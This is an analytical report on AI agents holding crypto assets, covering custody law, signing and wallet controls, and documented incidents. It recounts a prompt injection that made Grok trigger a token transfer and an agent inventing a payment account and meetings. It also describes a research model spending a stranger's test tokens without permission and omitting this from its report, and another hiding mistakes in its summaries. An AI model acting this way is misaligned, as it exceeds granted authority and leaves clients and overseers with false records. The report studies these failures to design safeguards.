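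In *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on a forum for Ethereum researchers, one contributor suggests using Amazon's cloud services to manage an agent's keys. The contributor says these services never show the agent the key, and that the owner can restrict where the agent operates and which outside services it uses. But checking only who is making a request won't help if the agent has gone wrong, so the rules also have to cover the amount and recipient of each transfer.

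Another option is a temporary key, often called a session key. The owner sets the service, or the code that governs the wallet, to accept this key only for certain transactions and only until a certain time. After that, the key stops working even if nobody has noticed a problem.

The signing service could be hacked or run dishonestly, so some designs divide the key. *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), a discussion draft that the SEC posted but did not write, describes advisers using outside technology to spread control of clients' keys. The forum discussion applies the idea to agents. Several servers each run a copy of the agent and store one share of the key. When enough of them agree on a transaction, they sign it jointly without putting the whole key together. If signing takes any three of five servers, a hacker who takes over two can't move anything.

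However, five copies of the same AI model may all make the same mistake. A false invoice that fools one copy could easily fool the others, and they would then agree to pay it. Dividing a key among copies of an agent therefore protects much better against theft of the key than against bad decisions. Giving a necessary share to a person, or to a simple program that enforces fixed limits, would help more.

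The agent can also run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the rest of the computer should not be able to read or alter. The key stays inside with the agent's code, so even the company that owns the server shouldn't be able to copy it. The forum's contributors acknowledge that sophisticated attacks could still break this protection, and that it may slow the agent down. The hardware can also certify that it ran the intended program without changes, but that program may still send money to the wrong person.

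Another proposal in the discussion would keep the key on the owner's phone or laptop. The device would sign only after checking a mathematical proof that the agent's published code had produced the transaction. The contributors considered such proofs extremely hard to generate for the most advanced AI models. Like protected hardware, the proofs would also show only which program made a decision, not whether the decision was sensible.

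### A separate wallet with a small balance

An owner can instead give the agent its own wallet and put only a little money in it. Delaroche expects agents to need wallets like this to pay one another for services without asking a person each time.

*Agentic wallet contracts*, documentation from the blockchain network TON, describes one way for an agent to hold assets. The agent creates its own private key. The owner then sets up a wallet governed by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract records the owner's address and the agent's public key, a number the network uses to check the agent's signatures. The agent can then sign transfers from this wallet but not from the owner's main one. At any time, the owner can withdraw the money or replace or cancel the agent's key.

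The agent has complete control over the assets in the wallet. TON warns that the agent could spend the whole balance before the owner reacts, and advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose. The contracts are a preview for developers and have not been formally audited, so TON recommends experimenting on a test network.

Small wallets can add up to a large sum. TON lets an owner connect any number of agents, each with its own wallet. An owner with 100 agents and $1,000 in each wallet has $100,000 at risk, and could lose all of it at once if the agents run on the same software and share a fault.

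Delaroche also warns that a company hosting many agents would be an obvious target for hackers, since it would have the keys to all their wallets. He suggests putting the money in a contract that sets how the agent may use it. This would combine a small balance with enforced limits, though a mistake in the contract's code could undo both protections.

### The key to everything

An agent with the owner's main private key can do anything with the assets that the owner can. Delaroche recommends giving an agent this key only for tests, even for users who run the agent on their own computer. Hackers could steal the key from the computer, and the agent could misunderstand its instructions. If a user asks it to exchange $500 for a token called UNI, for instance, it might sell UNI instead, buy the wrong token or accept a bad price.

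Some software keeps the key in a separate program that signs transactions for the agent. The agent never reads the key, so it can't accidentally reveal it. But unless the program limits what it signs, the agent can still empty the wallet.

Nobody can cancel an ordinary private key. If a thief has copied an agent's key, switching off the agent doesn't stop the thief from using it, so the owner must create a new key and move the assets to a new address before the thief takes them.

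The client can check the agent's reports against the public ledger, but a client who reads only the reports could still miss a theft.

### How much an agent could transfer out

Suppose a client has $1 million in crypto assets, and an agent starts sending money to a stranger. The owner takes three days to notice and revoke its access. If the agent has the full key, it can transfer the whole $1 million in minutes. If a signing service limits it to $2,000 a day, it can transfer at most:

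$2,000 × 3 = $6,000

The calculation depends on how the service counts a day. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent that starts at 11 p.m. on Monday and loses access at 11 p.m. on Thursday can use four daily limits, or $8,000. A limit on the total for any 24-hour period avoids this.

The next table compares the daily limit with a separate wallet that contains $5,000 and isn't topped up.

| Time until the owner revokes access | Limit of $2,000 a day | Separate wallet with $5,000 | Full key |
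|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $6,000 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| 30 days | $60,000 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| 90 days | $180,000 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| 500 days | $1 million | $5,000 | $1 million |

A daily limit slows losses but doesn't stop them, so somebody has to be watching. A client who relies on quarterly statements could lose $180,000 before seeing the first suspicious transfer. The separate wallet limits the total loss to its balance, but only while it isn't refilled. If the owner's software adds $2,000 every day, the losses grow as they would under a daily limit.

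Delaying an agent's actions, as one contributor to the forum discussion suggests, can reduce the loss further. If every transfer took effect after four days and the owner could cancel it before then, an owner who reacted within three days would lose nothing. A delay would suit large, infrequent payments better than trading.

These figures assume that something other than the agent enforces the limit. If the limit is only an instruction to the agent never to spend more than $2,000 a day, an agent that misreads or ignores it can spend more. The agent can also get around a limit set in the signing service if it can log in and change the settings.

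### Why a withdrawal ban doesn't limit trading losses

An agent that can't withdraw anything can still lose most of the account. Suppose it manages $1 million in a trading-only account and spends $200,000 on 100,000 tokens at $2 each. If nobody else will pay more than 20 cents per token, the tokens are worth $20,000 and the client has lost $180,000. That is thirty times as much as the agent could have transferred out in three days under the $2,000 daily limit.

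That money went to the seller. If the seller tricked the agent into buying, the trade has the same effect as a withdrawal, although the exchange records only a purchase. This trick is harder with shares in a large company, because many people trade them and the market price is easy to check. It is much easier with a token that hardly anyone trades, especially if the seller created it.

Frequent trading can also be expensive without any fraud. If the agent buys and sells the whole account twenty times, and each round trip costs 0.5 percent in fees and price differences, the account loses about $95,000 of its $1 million.

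Trading therefore needs its own limits. The owner could allow only widely traded assets, at prices within 1 percent of an independent quote, and cap total trading at $50,000 a day. Bad prices could then cost the client at most about $500 a day. These rules would not prevent losses when the whole market falls, and a cap this low would rule out many honest strategies.

### What FINRA has said about AI agents

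FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokerage firms, first covered the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA published the report in December 2025. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates FINRA's follow-up post on AI agents to 27 January 2026.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists the kinds of agents that brokerage firms are beginning to explore, including agents that analyse the market, devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. He warns that an agent may act without human approval or exceed the authority its user intended to give it. It may also take so many steps to reach a decision that nobody can easily trace how it got there. An agent trained towards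 a badly chosen goal could make decisions that harm investors.

Ruppert adds that the post creates no new requirements and that FINRA's existing rules continue to apply when firms use AI. Snell & Wilmer, in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), interprets the oversight report to mean that a firm's duties change materially once an AI system can act as well as write. The two positions are compatible because more of the existing rules apply when an agent places trades than when it drafts emails.

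FINRA's rules bind brokerage firms, so these statements don't decide when an investment adviser has custody under the SEC's rule. But as Debevoise notes, firms remain responsible for complying with the rules when they use AI tools. This supports assuming that an adviser probably can't avoid a duty under the SEC's rule by having software do the work.

### When a firm using the agent would have custody

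The conclusions below are inferences from the wording of the custody rule and from lawyers' accounts of the October 2026 proposal, not SEC rulings on AI agents. They assume that a registered adviser runs the agent for a private client and that the assets are funds or securities, which generally excludes bitcoin and ether.

Custody includes any authority to obtain possession of a client's assets, other than through authorised trading. An employee's authority can give the adviser custody, and an AI agent's should too, since the adviser chose to run the agent and can tell it what to do.

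If an AI agent proposes transactions and the client signs each one, the agent doesn't give the adviser custody. If one of the adviser's employees signs instead, the employee's key to the client's assets gives the adviser custody, whether or not the adviser uses an agent.

**Trading only.** An agent that can only trade in the client's account at an independent custodian probably does not give the adviser custody either. Under the SEC's abandoned 2023 proposal, an agent that traded without asking the client probably would have given the adviser custody, but the exception for discretionary trading proposed in 2026 suggests that it would not.

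Someone could also leave withdrawals switched on by mistake when connecting the agent. A&O Shearman notes that the 2026 proposal includes an exception for "inadvertent custody", a term lawyers usually use when a custodian's contract gives an adviser more power than the client intended. A wrong setting on an exchange account is a similar problem, but it isn't clear that the exception would cover it.

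An adviser whose agent can send a client's money to other people through a signing service probably has custody, even if the service limits the amount. The definition of custody has no minimum amount, so a limit of $2,000 a day reduces the possible loss without changing the adviser's legal position. The adviser would have a better argument against having custody if the service allowed only trades whose proceeds always return to the client's account. The 2026 proposal has an exception for standing letters of authorization, in which a client approves repeated payments to a named recipient in advance. Rules that let an agent pay only certain addresses resemble such a letter, although the client would have to choose the addresses.

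The proposal would treat signing services differently depending on where the key is. Dechert explains that an adviser has self-custody only if it holds part of a key, but that authority to obtain the key may still be custody. An adviser whose agent only sends requests to a signing service could therefore have custody without self-custody. That adviser would need a qualified custodian for the assets, and a software company that signs transactions usually isn't one.

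According to Legal 500, the proposal allows an adviser that keeps the keys itself to use another company's wallet software, as long as that company can't access the keys or move the assets alone. A service that stores the whole key and can read it would not qualify.

**Spending from a separate wallet.** If the adviser's computers store the agent's key, the adviser has custody of the money in that wallet, but not of the client's main wallet. Under the proposal, this would be self-custody, which is allowed only when no qualified custodian will hold the asset. An agent that pays bills is likely to use a popular stablecoin, for which custodians exist. Even if it used an obscure token that no custodian would hold, two people at the adviser would have to authorise every transfer, so the agent could not pay anyone on its own. The client's power to withdraw, which is the main safety feature of a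 wallet like TON's, is also hard to reconcile with the condition that only the adviser possess the keys.

If the agent uses the full key, the adviser plainly has custody. Moving the agent to a sister company would not change this, because a key held by a related person also counts, according to Legal 500.

Clients who run an agent on their own computers hold their own assets, and no firm has custody unless the software's supplier keeps a copy of the key or can give the agent orders. When another company hosts the agent and keeps its key, Delaroche calls that company a custodian, meaning that the client's money depends on the company's security. He is right about that, but the SEC's rule covers only advisers that are registered or required to be. A host that only provides computing power may not be an adviser, although one that charges for an agent's investment decisions might be.

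The custody definition is also a poor guide to how much a client could lose. If an agent can pay strangers up to $2,000 a day, the adviser probably has custody, with all the checks that follow. The adviser does not have custody if the agent can trade $1 million but withdraw nothing, even though one bad purchase could cost the client far more than $2,000.

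## What has gone wrong when AI agents could move money?

The best-documented losses involve agents that could send assets to strangers. In February 2026 one agent gave away tokens worth at least $250,000 by mistake, and in May an attacker used two AI systems to take more than $150,000 from a wallet. In other cases thieves obtained credentials, or an agent left something important out of its report. Separate custody would have prevented some of these losses but not others.

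### The wallet that belonged to a chatbot

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI that answers posts on the social network X. Bankr is a crypto service whose bot carries out plain-language instructions, such as a request to swap one token for another. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, so Grok's account had one. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to a Bankr statement in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

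On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankr's bot to send tokens to the attacker. The attacker never had the private key, but the bot treated the instruction as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $155,000 to $200,000 according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026).

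A Bankr membership token in the wallet had given the agent wider powers to make transfers. CryptoSlate reported that the attacker found the token there, but BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker sent it. If the attacker did send it, an outsider expanded the agent's powers just by giving it a token.

An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the program, and nothing else stopped the transfer. Bankr said about 80 percent of the money came back. The DRB Task Force replied that the attacker had offered to return it only after the token's community identified him. A thief who had hidden his identity better might have kept everything. BeInCrypto valued the transfer at about $174,000, so the remaining 20 percent, roughly $35,000, was still in dispute.

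Bankr also said that it "doesn't custody" the wallet or hold its keys. But its service signed and sent the transfer, and under the SEC's definition, authority to obtain the assets counts as custody just as holding a key does. Bankr pointed out that account owners could already stop its bot from acting on replies posted on X, but that option was little help for a wallet that no person was looking after.

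### A gift a thousand times too large

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created the trading agent Lobstar Wilde and, on 20 February 2026, gave it a crypto wallet. Two days later, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, a widely traded crypto asset, to pay for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52.4 million. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent 53M LOBSTAR* valued them at about $442,000, while Sikder's (2026) *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* valued them at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer.

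Both figures probably overstate what the tokens would have fetched, because selling such a large holding of an obscure token drives down its price. The recipient sold part of the holding for about $40,000.

The cause is uncertain. Observers cited by Whale Alert blamed a misplaced decimal point or a fault in the agent's interface. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead describes a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, so it mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase.

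In a post quoted by ForkLog (2026), the agent claimed that it had meant to send four dollars. But Sikder reported that it sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which would make the intended gift worth about $250 even at the lower valuation.

Whatever the cause, a limit of $500 on each payment, enforced outside the agent, would have allowed the gift and blocked the mistake.

### The shop that Claude ran

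In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers and kept notes on the shop's balances. Employees of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, restocked the shelves.

The shop took payment through Venmo, a US payment app. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that for a time the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't give a sum or report that any customer lost money. A payment to a nonexistent account should fail, but the made-up account name could have belonged to a stranger.

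The shop lost money in more ordinary ways. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and gave some goods away. It also turned down profitable offers. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

It also invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Custody law has someone other than the manager provide the client's statement, mainly because managers may lie. An agent that notes down meetings that never happened keeps unreliable records even if it has no motive to steal.

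### A manager with the same blind spots

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better records of its stock and costs. The agent could not make purchases directly, so a person had to check each one. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is unclear how much the human check contributed.

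Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, kept trying to trick the agent. One proposed a contract, worth about $260, to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent was ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Someone else persuaded it, without evidence, that an employee had won an election to run the business.

Anthropic had also appointed a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the first from being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so shared many weaknesses. An AI supervisor that runs on the same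 model as the manager has a problem similar to that of an affiliated custodian, since whatever misleads the manager may also mislead the supervisor.

### How often manipulation works in tests

*FinVault* (2026) measured manipulation on a larger scale, testing financial agents with 856 attacks in 31 scenarios based on regulatory cases. Up to 50 percent of the attacks succeeded on the most vulnerable models, and even the most robust had exploitable weaknesses in about 21 percent of cases. Attacks disguised as ordinary financial business worked better than purely technical ones. Defences that caught more attacks also tended to raise more false alarms.

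An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose an attack works one time in five, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

An agent that resists 80 percent of attempts would probably still lose money to a persistent attacker. Repeated attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that refuses one version of a request may refuse the next for the same reason, but attackers also learn from their failures.

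*APort Vault* (2026) points out that most published tests measure whether the model itself refuses. It set out to compare the model's refusals with a separate program that checks every payment against fixed rules. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people made 4,371 attempts to get a payment agent to break its rules. The researchers replayed these attempts on 14 models from eight laboratories, with and without the separate check, and completed 225,964 evaluations. This comparison is more useful for custody than another ranking of models, because a rule that allows only approved recipients will block a payment to a stranger however persuasive the attacker is, though it won't detect a false invoice from an approved supplier.

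Some attackers can manipulate an agent without talking to it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) showed in experiments that outsiders could trigger unauthorised crypto transfers by agents built with ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for making trading agents. One method was to plant false information in the material the agent works from. The finance tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) include similar attacks designed to manipulate an agent's trades without the user's knowledge, which a ban on withdrawals would not stop.

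It is hard to say whether newer models will be safer, because a better model may be harder to fool but also more useful to an attacker who succeeds. In WASP, a test of agents that browse the web, planted instructions partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) attributes this to the agents' limited capability and predicts that the gap between partial and full success will close as they improve.

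### Stolen credentials

On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the Grok incident, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to reimburse every loss. The total loss is unconfirmed, but Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reported that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. Three addresses linked to the attacker together held $440,000.

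Experts disagreed about the cause. Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr's bot. But one victim found no sign that anyone had logged in to his Bankr account, which suggested the attacker had the private keys. *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), from the crypto security auditor QuillAudits, also lists a $170,000 loss at Bankr under compromised keys. Stolen keys would better explain why Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets and create new ones on a clean device.

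A larger theft in November did not involve an AI agent, as far as is known, but it shows how a program's trading credentials can be leaked and misused. A customer of the crypto exchange Lighter used outside software that leaked his API key, a credential that lets a program operate an account. The thief used the key to move the customer's money into an investment pool on the exchange, then withdrew money from the pool as an investor in it.

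Lighter's automatic safeguard paused withdrawals, and the exchange returned about $5 million, according to The Block's *Lighter reopens withdrawals after trader's API key leak* (2026). Outside analysts estimated the losses at $15.5 million. If they are right, the customer got back about a third. Lighter no longer accepts an API key alone as authority for a transfer to a public pool.

### Spending that an agent didn't report

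On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent tokens from a stranger's wallet. Its task was to update a crypto trading app and run the code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Using Sepolia costs a fee in test tokens, which have no market value. OpenAI had not given the model a wallet or permission to spend.

The model tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then checked 362 addresses whose keys anyone could work out from publicly known recovery phrases, and found one with enough tokens to pay the fee. In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether spending them was permissible and concluded that it was, because the keys were public and the tokens worthless. It finished the task and did not mention the spending in its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending 91 days later in an audit of earlier runs (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue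 OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*).

The wallet paid only network fees and no tokens went to another wallet, so "robbed" is a strong word for this. OpenAI withheld the amount, and nobody has identified the owner, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. But the same reasoning would be dangerous with real money, since an agent might also judge that a client would hardly miss a small sum. The case also shows that an agent without a wallet can still spend if it has internet access and can find someone else's credentials.

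OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour on 16 September. In one, a model used an exposed API key without permission and invented the data it failed to get. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions into its task summaries to hide mistakes from users. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that these disclosures don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. The evidence on false reports therefore consists of individual cases, with nothing comparable to *FinVault*'s attack success rates.

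### What separate custody would have changed

These incidents are a poor guide to how often agents lose money. Journalists prefer to report large or strange losses, and companies choose what to disclose. There is also no count of the agents that handled money without trouble, so we can't calculate a loss rate. Some of the evidence is also artificial or old. The shop's customers enjoyed trying to fool it, and its first manager, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is far behind current models.

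The cases are more useful for identifying which safeguard would have stopped which loss. The table assumes that an independent custodian holds the assets, sends statements to the owner, and pays other people only with the owner's approval or within limits the owner set.

| Case | Power used | Loss | Recovered | Effect of separate custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | Sending tokens to anyone | $155,000 to $200,000 | About 80% | Prevented, if a person had to approve the payment |
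| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Sending tokens to anyone | $250,000 to $442,000 on paper | None reported | Limited to the agent's allowance for gifts |
| Claude's shop, invented account, 2025 | Telling customers where to pay | Not reported | Not reported | Revealed sooner |
| Claude's shop, sales below cost, 2025 | Setting prices | Not reported | Not reported | No difference |
| 14 Bankr wallets, May 2026 | Disputed | Total unconfirmed | Bankr promised full repayment | Probably prevented, if the custodian guarded the keys well |
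| Lighter customer, November 2026 (no known AI agent) | Moving money within the exchange | About $15.5 million, by outside estimates | About $5 million | No difference, since the exchange already held the assets |
| OpenAI's research model, June 2026 | Using a stranger's key | Test tokens, amount withheld | Not reported | No difference, since the model had no assets to manage |

In the first row, much depends on whom the custodian obeys. Grok only wrote a reply, and another company's service, Bankr, moved the tokens, so the two powers were already separate in a sense. That didn't help because Bankr treated Grok's reply as an instruction from the owner. A bank that took payment orders from the agent on the same terms would have sent the money too.

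Venmo already kept outside records that would have shown that customers' payments to the shop's invented account were not arriving. A person comparing those records with the list of sales could have noticed after the first missing payment. The same records would have shown the sales made below cost as genuine payments.

At Lighter, a separate firm held the assets, but its rules let a trading credential move them into a pool from which someone else could withdraw. The exchange limited the loss because it could pause withdrawals for everyone. A customer holding his own keys on an ordinary blockchain would have had nobody who could pause withdrawals for him.

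## Should AI agents be kept from holding the assets they manage?

AI agents should generally be kept from holding assets that belong to a firm's clients. The reasons for keeping clients' assets away from Madoff, who stole on purpose, apply just as well to a careless or gullible manager, and an AI agent can be both. Those reasons are weaker when the sums are small or when people use agents to manage their own money. A separate custodian also protects clients less if it runs on the same AI model as the manager or gets its information from the manager.

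### The argument from Madoff

The argument has three premises:

1. A manager who also controls the assets and the records can take or lose the assets and hide the loss.
2. Clients can't discover the loss from the manager's own reports.
3. If someone independent holds the assets, the manager can no longer hide the loss.

These premises show that clients need evidence from someone other than the manager, but they don't quite prove that managers should never hold client assets. The SEC accepted something like all three in 2009 and still decided that a ban would cost small investors too much.

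The first premise may apply to AI agents even though they have no use for luxuries. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that money helps with almost any goal, so an agent might seek it as a means to something else. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit and launches a pyramid scheme.

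That example is hypothetical, but the premise doesn't depend on it, because an agent can lose assets without wanting any. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens by mistake. Marino and Juels also mention AIxbt, an agent that sent an attacker $100,000 worth of ether after the attacker covertly gave it a command. Neither loss depended on a false report. Agents also misreport, as when OpenAI's research model left its spending out of its summary, and a false report can let a small loss continue for a long time. A client has reason to worry if the agent is prone to any of these failures. The evidence that agents can be manipulated is much stronger than the evidence that they misreport.

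AI agents are in one respect less suited than people to hold client assets. Surprise examinations work partly because advisers fear prison and the loss of their careers, and an agent faces neither. Penalties can still deter the firm that runs the agent, but only from faults it knows about.

The second premise is about as true of agents as of people, though outsiders have more to check with agents. Developers can often read an agent's recorded reasoning, which nobody could do with Madoff. But OpenAI took 91 days to discover its model's spending, and a client may never see the records. The records are useful only if software other than the agent writes them, since an agent's own notes can be as unreliable as those from Anthropic's shop. For crypto assets, the client can also look up the balance on the public ledger.

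The third premise depends on what the independent holder does. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that buys a plane ticket. The user could give the agent a credit card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but that limit would hold only if the agent followed it. They propose that the booking service store the card and enforce the limit instead. Someone might still trick the agent into buying the wrong ticket, but it couldn't spend more than the limit.

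South and colleagues acknowledge that the firm enforcing the limit then becomes "a critical point of failure", as Bankr was for Grok's wallet.

The comparison with Madoff is weakest on timing. His fraud lasted for decades because nobody outside could see it, so an honest outside record would have ended it. An agent with a private key can lose everything in minutes, even while people are watching the ledger. For agents, the main benefit of a separate custodian is that it can refuse a payment before the money leaves.

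### Cost and delay

A custodian may cost more than it is worth on a small balance. The five crypto investment firms that opposed the SEC's 2023 proposal argued that compulsory outside custody would raise fees. According to Blockworks, they wrote that a custodian needs "a large upfront investment of operational resources" to support a new asset. This is a good objection for obscure tokens but a poor one for dollars, because a bank or card company already holds most people's money and can set a spending limit on a card.

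Delay is a more serious problem. An agent is supposed to save its user time, but Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that it saves less if the user has to confirm every action. UK payment rules generally require customers to prove who they are in two ways, such as a password and a fingerprint, and to know the amount and the recipient. The article suggests that an existing exemption may help by letting customers list trusted merchants and skip the extra step for later payments.

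Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month, 36 of them from listed shops. The user then has to confirm only the other four, and is more likely to read each one.

Delay is a good reason not to make a person approve every payment, but it doesn't justify letting the agent hold the money. A custodian can check each payment against a list of approved recipients in a fraction of a second, and brokers already carry out customers' trades without asking for confirmation.

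### Limits in code instead of a separate firm

A program can also enforce limits without a bank, as signing services do. Philips (2026), an engineer at Lead Bank, describes a wallet of this kind in *Why agentic commerce needs wallets built for policy and auditability*. The wallet can also request an extra approval when a payment falls outside its limits.

Simultaneous requests can get past a daily spending limit. Suppose the limit is $2,000, and two copies of an agent each ask to spend $1,500 at the same moment. If the wallet checks both requests against the amount spent so far, which is zero, it approves both and $3,000 is spent. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that avoids this by reserving the money before it issues a single-use credential. The first request reserves $1,500, which leaves only $500 available, so the second request fails.

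Agents can also get around a limit by passing work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent this. With these credentials, an agent allowed to spend $100 can't authorise a second agent to spend $1,000.

Someone still has to write the limits, and South and colleagues suggest that users describe what they want in ordinary language, have a language model turn it into strict rules, and check the result. This is convenient, but the model may misinterpret the request. If a user writes "pay my suppliers up to $500", meaning $500 a month, the model might set a limit of $500 per payment. Ten payments in a month would then total $5,000. South and colleagues accept that users may miss subtle errors of this kind.

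Well-written code can protect a client from the agent about as well as a custodian can, but not from the firm that runs the agent if that firm can rewrite the code. Spending limits would not have stopped Madoff if he could have changed them himself. But if nobody can change the code, mistakes in it can't be corrected.

Veda and Bluprynt's *Vaults as Qualified Custodians* (2026), a white paper from companies with products to sell, argues that vaults run by code can do a custodian's job and let outsiders verify the assets continuously. The companies accept that some risks remain and that vaults should have to meet conditions. One condition should be that the firm managing the money can't change the vault's rules on its own.

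Continuous verification improves on a quarterly statement, but seeing a theft doesn't stop or reverse it. Marino and Juels add that crypto addresses don't include names, so a victim may not know who has the money, although exchanges may identify a thief who converts crypto into ordinary money.

### Custodians that fail

Requiring a custodian could make assets less safe, because custodians lose assets too, as FTX's customers found. It would do so if the risk that the custodian fails is greater than the risk that the agent loses the assets.

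Suppose an agent with the full key to a $50,000 account has a 2 percent chance each year of sending everything to a thief. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. Now suppose a custodian holds the assets and limits the agent to 5 percent of the account, but has a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything itself:

(2% × 5% × $50,000) + (0.5% × $50,000) = $50 + $250 = $300

On these figures, the client is clearly better off with the custodian. If the custodian's own chance of failure were 3 percent, the expected loss would be $1,550 and the client would be better off without it. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk. A regulated bank is probably much less likely to lose a client's assets than an agent that strangers can talk to, but an unregulated exchange might not be.

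### Whose money is at risk

A person who lets an agent hold their own money chose the software, can switch it off and will bear any loss. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce wants regulators to protect the freedom to make that choice. Companies already sell wallets to such people. The Paypers' *OwlTing launches AI agent wallet for stablecoin payments* describes one in which an AI assistant makes payments within limits the user sets, and the user's device stores the keys.

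A firm's client may not know that the firm uses an AI agent, and usually can't switch the agent off. If the firm does without a custodian, it keeps the saving while the client takes most of the risk. That is a good reason to regulate the firm more strictly than someone experimenting at home.

According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also holds a firm and its senior managers responsible, even if another company supplied the AI. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs.

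The freedom to risk one's own money doesn't extend to the harm an agent can do to strangers. Marino and Juels worry more about this harm than about the user's losses. In their pyramid scheme example, the victims are outsiders, and the program that takes their money could keep running after someone shut the agent down. This gives exchanges and wallet providers a reason to watch what agents do with crypto, but it gives the government little reason to decide who holds an ordinary user's grocery money.

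### When AI agents run both sides

A custodian might use an AI agent to decide which payments to approve, and an accountant might use another to examine the records. If both run on the same model as the manager's agent, all three could make the same mistake.

Suppose two agents each fail to spot 10 percent of false invoices, and a payment goes through only if both approve it. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 1 percent. More generally, if r is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both miss a false invoice is:

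0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation between the agents' mistakes | Chance that both miss a false invoice | False invoices paid out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (always the same) | 10% | 100 |

With a correlation of 1, the second agent adds nothing. The correlation between two real agents depends on their models, their instructions and the documents they see, so each firm would have to measure it for its own business. The shopkeeper and chief executive agents at Anthropic's shop ran on the same model, and they are a discouraging example.

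Running the manager's agent and the examiner's agent on models from different companies should help, but not much if both read the same forged document. Primeo's custodian, administrator and auditor were different firms with human staff, and all of them relied on Madoff's figures. An examiner's agent therefore needs to get its records directly from the bank or DTC, rather than from the manager's agent. In 1992 the SEC made the mistake of getting DTC records from Madoff instead of from DTC.

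Common control of the manager's agent and the custodian's agent is worse than a shared model, because a person who can change both agents' instructions can make them agree. The SEC's test for an operationally independent affiliate could be adapted to prevent this. The manager's staff should have no login that lets them change the custodian's agent, its payment rules or its logs, and the two agents' supervisors shouldn't report to the same boss.

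Two unrelated firms could meet all these conditions and still buy the same model from the same supplier. An update that made the model easier to fool would affect both on the same day, so at least one of the checks on a large payment should be something other than a language model. A simple program that rejects any recipient not on a list will miss many frauds, but a cleverly worded message won't make it accept an unlisted recipient.

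### Can an agent be the second signature?

The SEC's proposed two-person condition for advisers that hold clients' crypto would probably exclude an AI agent.

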